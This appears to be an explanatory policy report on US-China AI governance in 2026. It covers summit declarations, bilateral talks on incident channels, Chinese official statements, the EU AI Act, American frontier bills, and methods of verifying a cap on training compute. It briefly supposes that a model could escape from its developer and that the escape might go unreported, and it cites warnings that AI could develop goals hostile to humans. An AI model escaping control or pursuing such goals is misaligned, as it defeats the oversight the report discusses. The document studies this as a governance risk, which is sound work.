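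Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, summarises China's position as "AI safety is a global public good", and argues that a few nations should not monopolise decisions about risk. This argument appeals to countries that the United States denied easy access to chips under its short-lived diffusion rule. Critics answer that the Chinese-led organisation would help Beijing shape standards and sell Chinese infrastructure. The Chinese plan also sets no limit on frontier training and creates no inspectors, so it would do little about the dangers of the race itself, though its supporters could fairly say the same of the American plan.

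### What governments have signed since Bletchley

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The table lists the main texts governments have adopted since then.

| Text | United States | China | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | signed | signed | cooperation on identifying frontier risks; nothing binding |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | signed | did not sign | work on thresholds for severe risk; nothing binding |
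| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | signed, not ratified | did not sign | legal protection of human rights and democracy in countries that ratify |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | refused | signed | support for inclusive and sustainable AI; nothing binding |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | refused | refused | human responsibility for weapons that use AI; nothing binding |
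| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | signed | signed | voluntary cooperation, mainly on wider use and benefits |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China did not join a second agreement there, in which some governments and companies planned tests of new models. In Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below them.

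The United States and China also supported each other's resolutions at the UN General Assembly in 2024, the American one on safe and trustworthy AI and the Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their own. In February 2026, however, the United States voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI.

Both powers have thus signed broad texts that commit them to little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that international meetings have moved away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, even as new models revived attention to the risks. The New Delhi declaration had more than three times as many signatories as the Bletchley one, but the increase does not represent progress on extreme risks.

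### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the only substantive agreement on AI risk that the two leaders reached in those years, though QOSHE's *Why the US and China must confront the growing risks of AI* (2026) calls it modest, even obvious.

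President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive, saying the meeting had put AI on a more pragmatic footing. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists from the United States and elsewhere were unsure how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

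When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which used Trump's preferred name for AI and was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

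Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. This matters because a government might prefer not to report that a model had escaped from one of its own companies. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott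 Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

China's account of the meeting gave few details. The understanding covers more than the nuclear statement of 2024, but neither side has said what counts as involvement. The term could include a commander who approves a list of targets in seconds. The talks have produced ways to communicate in a crisis, which could be valuable, but they have not limited what either country may build.

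### What Chinese officials say about extreme risk

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the risks of AI. The essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

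The essay may be less significant than it first appears. Some readers took it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy, and some understood the Chinese term as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay does not call for slowing down, and Chinese companies show little sign of it. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea".

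Two months earlier, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had listed six major risks from AI, with threats to political and ideological security first (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen also named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a dangerous advance in hacking. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, noted that Chen's essay did not mention human extinction and that China had rejected American warnings as "fearmongering".

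Like *Qiushi*, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, raises the subject, naming loss of control as a risk. Miailhe welcomed the framework, which is non-binding guidance. Chinese officials probably now consider extreme risk a respectable subject but a lower priority than social stability and growth. Binding rules requiring companies to test for loss of control before training or releasing a model would be much stronger evidence of concern than another essay.

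### The rules in December 2026

The table compares the main rules and proposals. Three of the rows cover American bills, none of which is law.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Main power or duty | Open weights | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force; enforcement since August 2026 | evaluate models, restrict sales, fine developers | lighter duties below the systemic-risk level | same rules for anyone selling in the EU |
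| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | government evaluators, safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities | no separate system reported | hard to enforce on developers abroad |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | approval before release | approval would come before weights are public | could bar unapproved models from the US market |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill | independent evaluation, power to block dangerous models | no separate system reported | hard to enforce on developers abroad |
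| China's planned legislation | announced November 2026 | safety standards from development to use | government encourages open release | public services already need approval |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal | oversight, disclosure and independent checks | not settled | would depend on who joins |

The American entries on foreign models are inferences from how the bills would work.

The EU has the strongest general powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of free, open models below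 that threshold are exempt from most of the documentation requirements.

DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was well under the threshold. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters on each token, so it would have reached it after

10²⁵ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

That is less text than Alibaba used for Qwen2.5 in 2024, so K3 is very probably above the threshold. The Commission could restrict Moonshot's sales in Europe, but it would have much more trouble stopping people from using weights they had already downloaded.

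*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three American bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, in effect allowing it to ban fully automated research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. This could seriously deter open releases, since a developer can't recall the copies.

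Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 5.5 months, it will grow almost tenfold in that time.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems. The government had included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. China's 2023 rules apply mainly to services offered to the public, so a new law could extend control to the training of models, but Beijing has not published a text.

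Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November and plans to pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Stan reports that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so the compact may have to be very general or go ahead without the United States.

### Does fear of China block regulation in Congress?

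In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI rules, including Senator Ted Cruz, said the ban would help the United States beat China. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to save the ban by tying it to broadband money. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The argument about competition with China may have weakened regulation more in the states. After the fight over California's SB 1047, state legislators shifted their focus from liability to transparency, and the main new bills would have required developers to publish safety protocols, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Competition with China was only one of several objections to SB 1047, so it's hard to say how much of this shift it explains.

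Support for AI regulation in Congress grew in 2026 even as Chinese models caught up, which suggests that fear of China was not the main obstacle to it. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly fallen from months to weeks after Kimi K3 came out. That same week, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, legislators unveiled a bill, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, that would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

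Alarm about the models themselves seems to have mattered more. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a shift in Washington to the announcement of Mythos in April, after the administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. The administration has since gone further than Congress. Its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the government's current practice of approving releases.

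AI bills in Congress also faced ordinary obstacles. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus in Congress partly to Trump's opposition to regulation. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

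The longest argument was over state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft Great American AI Act of June would have overridden some of them for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would still have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). A Senate draft combined a federal power to block unsafe models with another override of state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The December bills dropped the override, which made them stronger but may have lost them votes. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the first FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one.

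Competition with China still affects how legislators write and promote their bills. The June draft would have had CAISI assess competitors' AI systems as well as American ones, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases praised the FRONTIER Act for "preserving America's leadership in AI". Rivalry can therefore be an argument for regulation too, especially of Chinese models. The US government had not decided by July whether to restrict Chinese models with open weights.

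So the claim is too strong as an account of Congress, though Congress has not yet passed any of these bills and fear of China could still help defeat them. A vote on the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities would be the best test of the claim, because those limits could shrink the US lead.

Passing a law would also not solve the staffing problem. Representative Ro Khanna wrote in a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) that CAISI had lost two leaders between April and July, one of them after four days, and cited reports that the administration had blocked it from publishing some assessments. Khanna opposes the administration, but the departures are public. An agency in that condition would struggle to station evaluators in every frontier company.

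### Checking a limit on training

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap training runs. DeepSeek's H800s averaged about 340 trillion useful operations a second, or roughly 1.1 × 10²² in a year. The number of such chips needed for a run is therefore

chips = training compute / (1.1 × 10²² × years)

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would need about 3,600 chips for three months and draw around five megawatts, which many ordinary data centres can supply. Over the same period, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 360,000 chips and 500 megawatts. A government would find it very hard to hide a site of that size from satellites, so inspectors could probably enforce a high cap much sooner than a low one.

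They would first need a count of the chips. Sales records would help, since only a few companies make advanced ones. Inspectors could then visit registered sites and check a random sample. If a country had secretly moved a fraction f of its registered chips, the chance of missing this in a sample of n would be

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of a country's registered chips were missing, inspectors who checked a random sample of 300 would miss the cheating only about 5% of the time, however many chips the country had. But sampling can't reveal chips that nobody registered. CNAS's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight months if someone gathered them in one place.

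Developers would also have to report large runs. The EU already requires developers to give notice within two weeks of meeting its threshold or learning that they will meet it. President Biden's 2023 order required American companies to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Checking such reports is harder than collecting them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's parameters and that the developer keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and see whether the results matched the fingerprints.

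| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | how many chips a country bought legally | usable now, but misses smuggling |
| Satellite images and power data | where the largest data centres are | usable now |
| Visits to data centres | whether registered chips are there | usable once governments allow access |
| Location checks by software | roughly where a chip is | early products, not proven against a hostile government |
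| Sealed records and repeated training | what the chips were used for | research, not ready for use between rivals |

Even with perfect records of computing use, governments would still miss some advances in AI capability. R1's extra training cost only about 5% as much as V3's official run, yet it greatly improved the model's reasoning. Most of that training consists of generating answers, which looks much like serving customers. Better methods would also weaken a fixed cap on computing. At the rate of improvement Woodward and Rogoyski cite, developers could stay within the cap after two years and still train models that would have needed eight times as much computing when it was agreed. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would make violations easier to hide.

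Building trust in the equipment may take longer than engineering it. An inspector would want chips that could report their location and perhaps be shut off remotely, which are much the same functions that Beijing suspected the H20 of having. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept these functions in an American chip unless their own engineers could examine the design, and American officials would want the same access to Huawei's designs.
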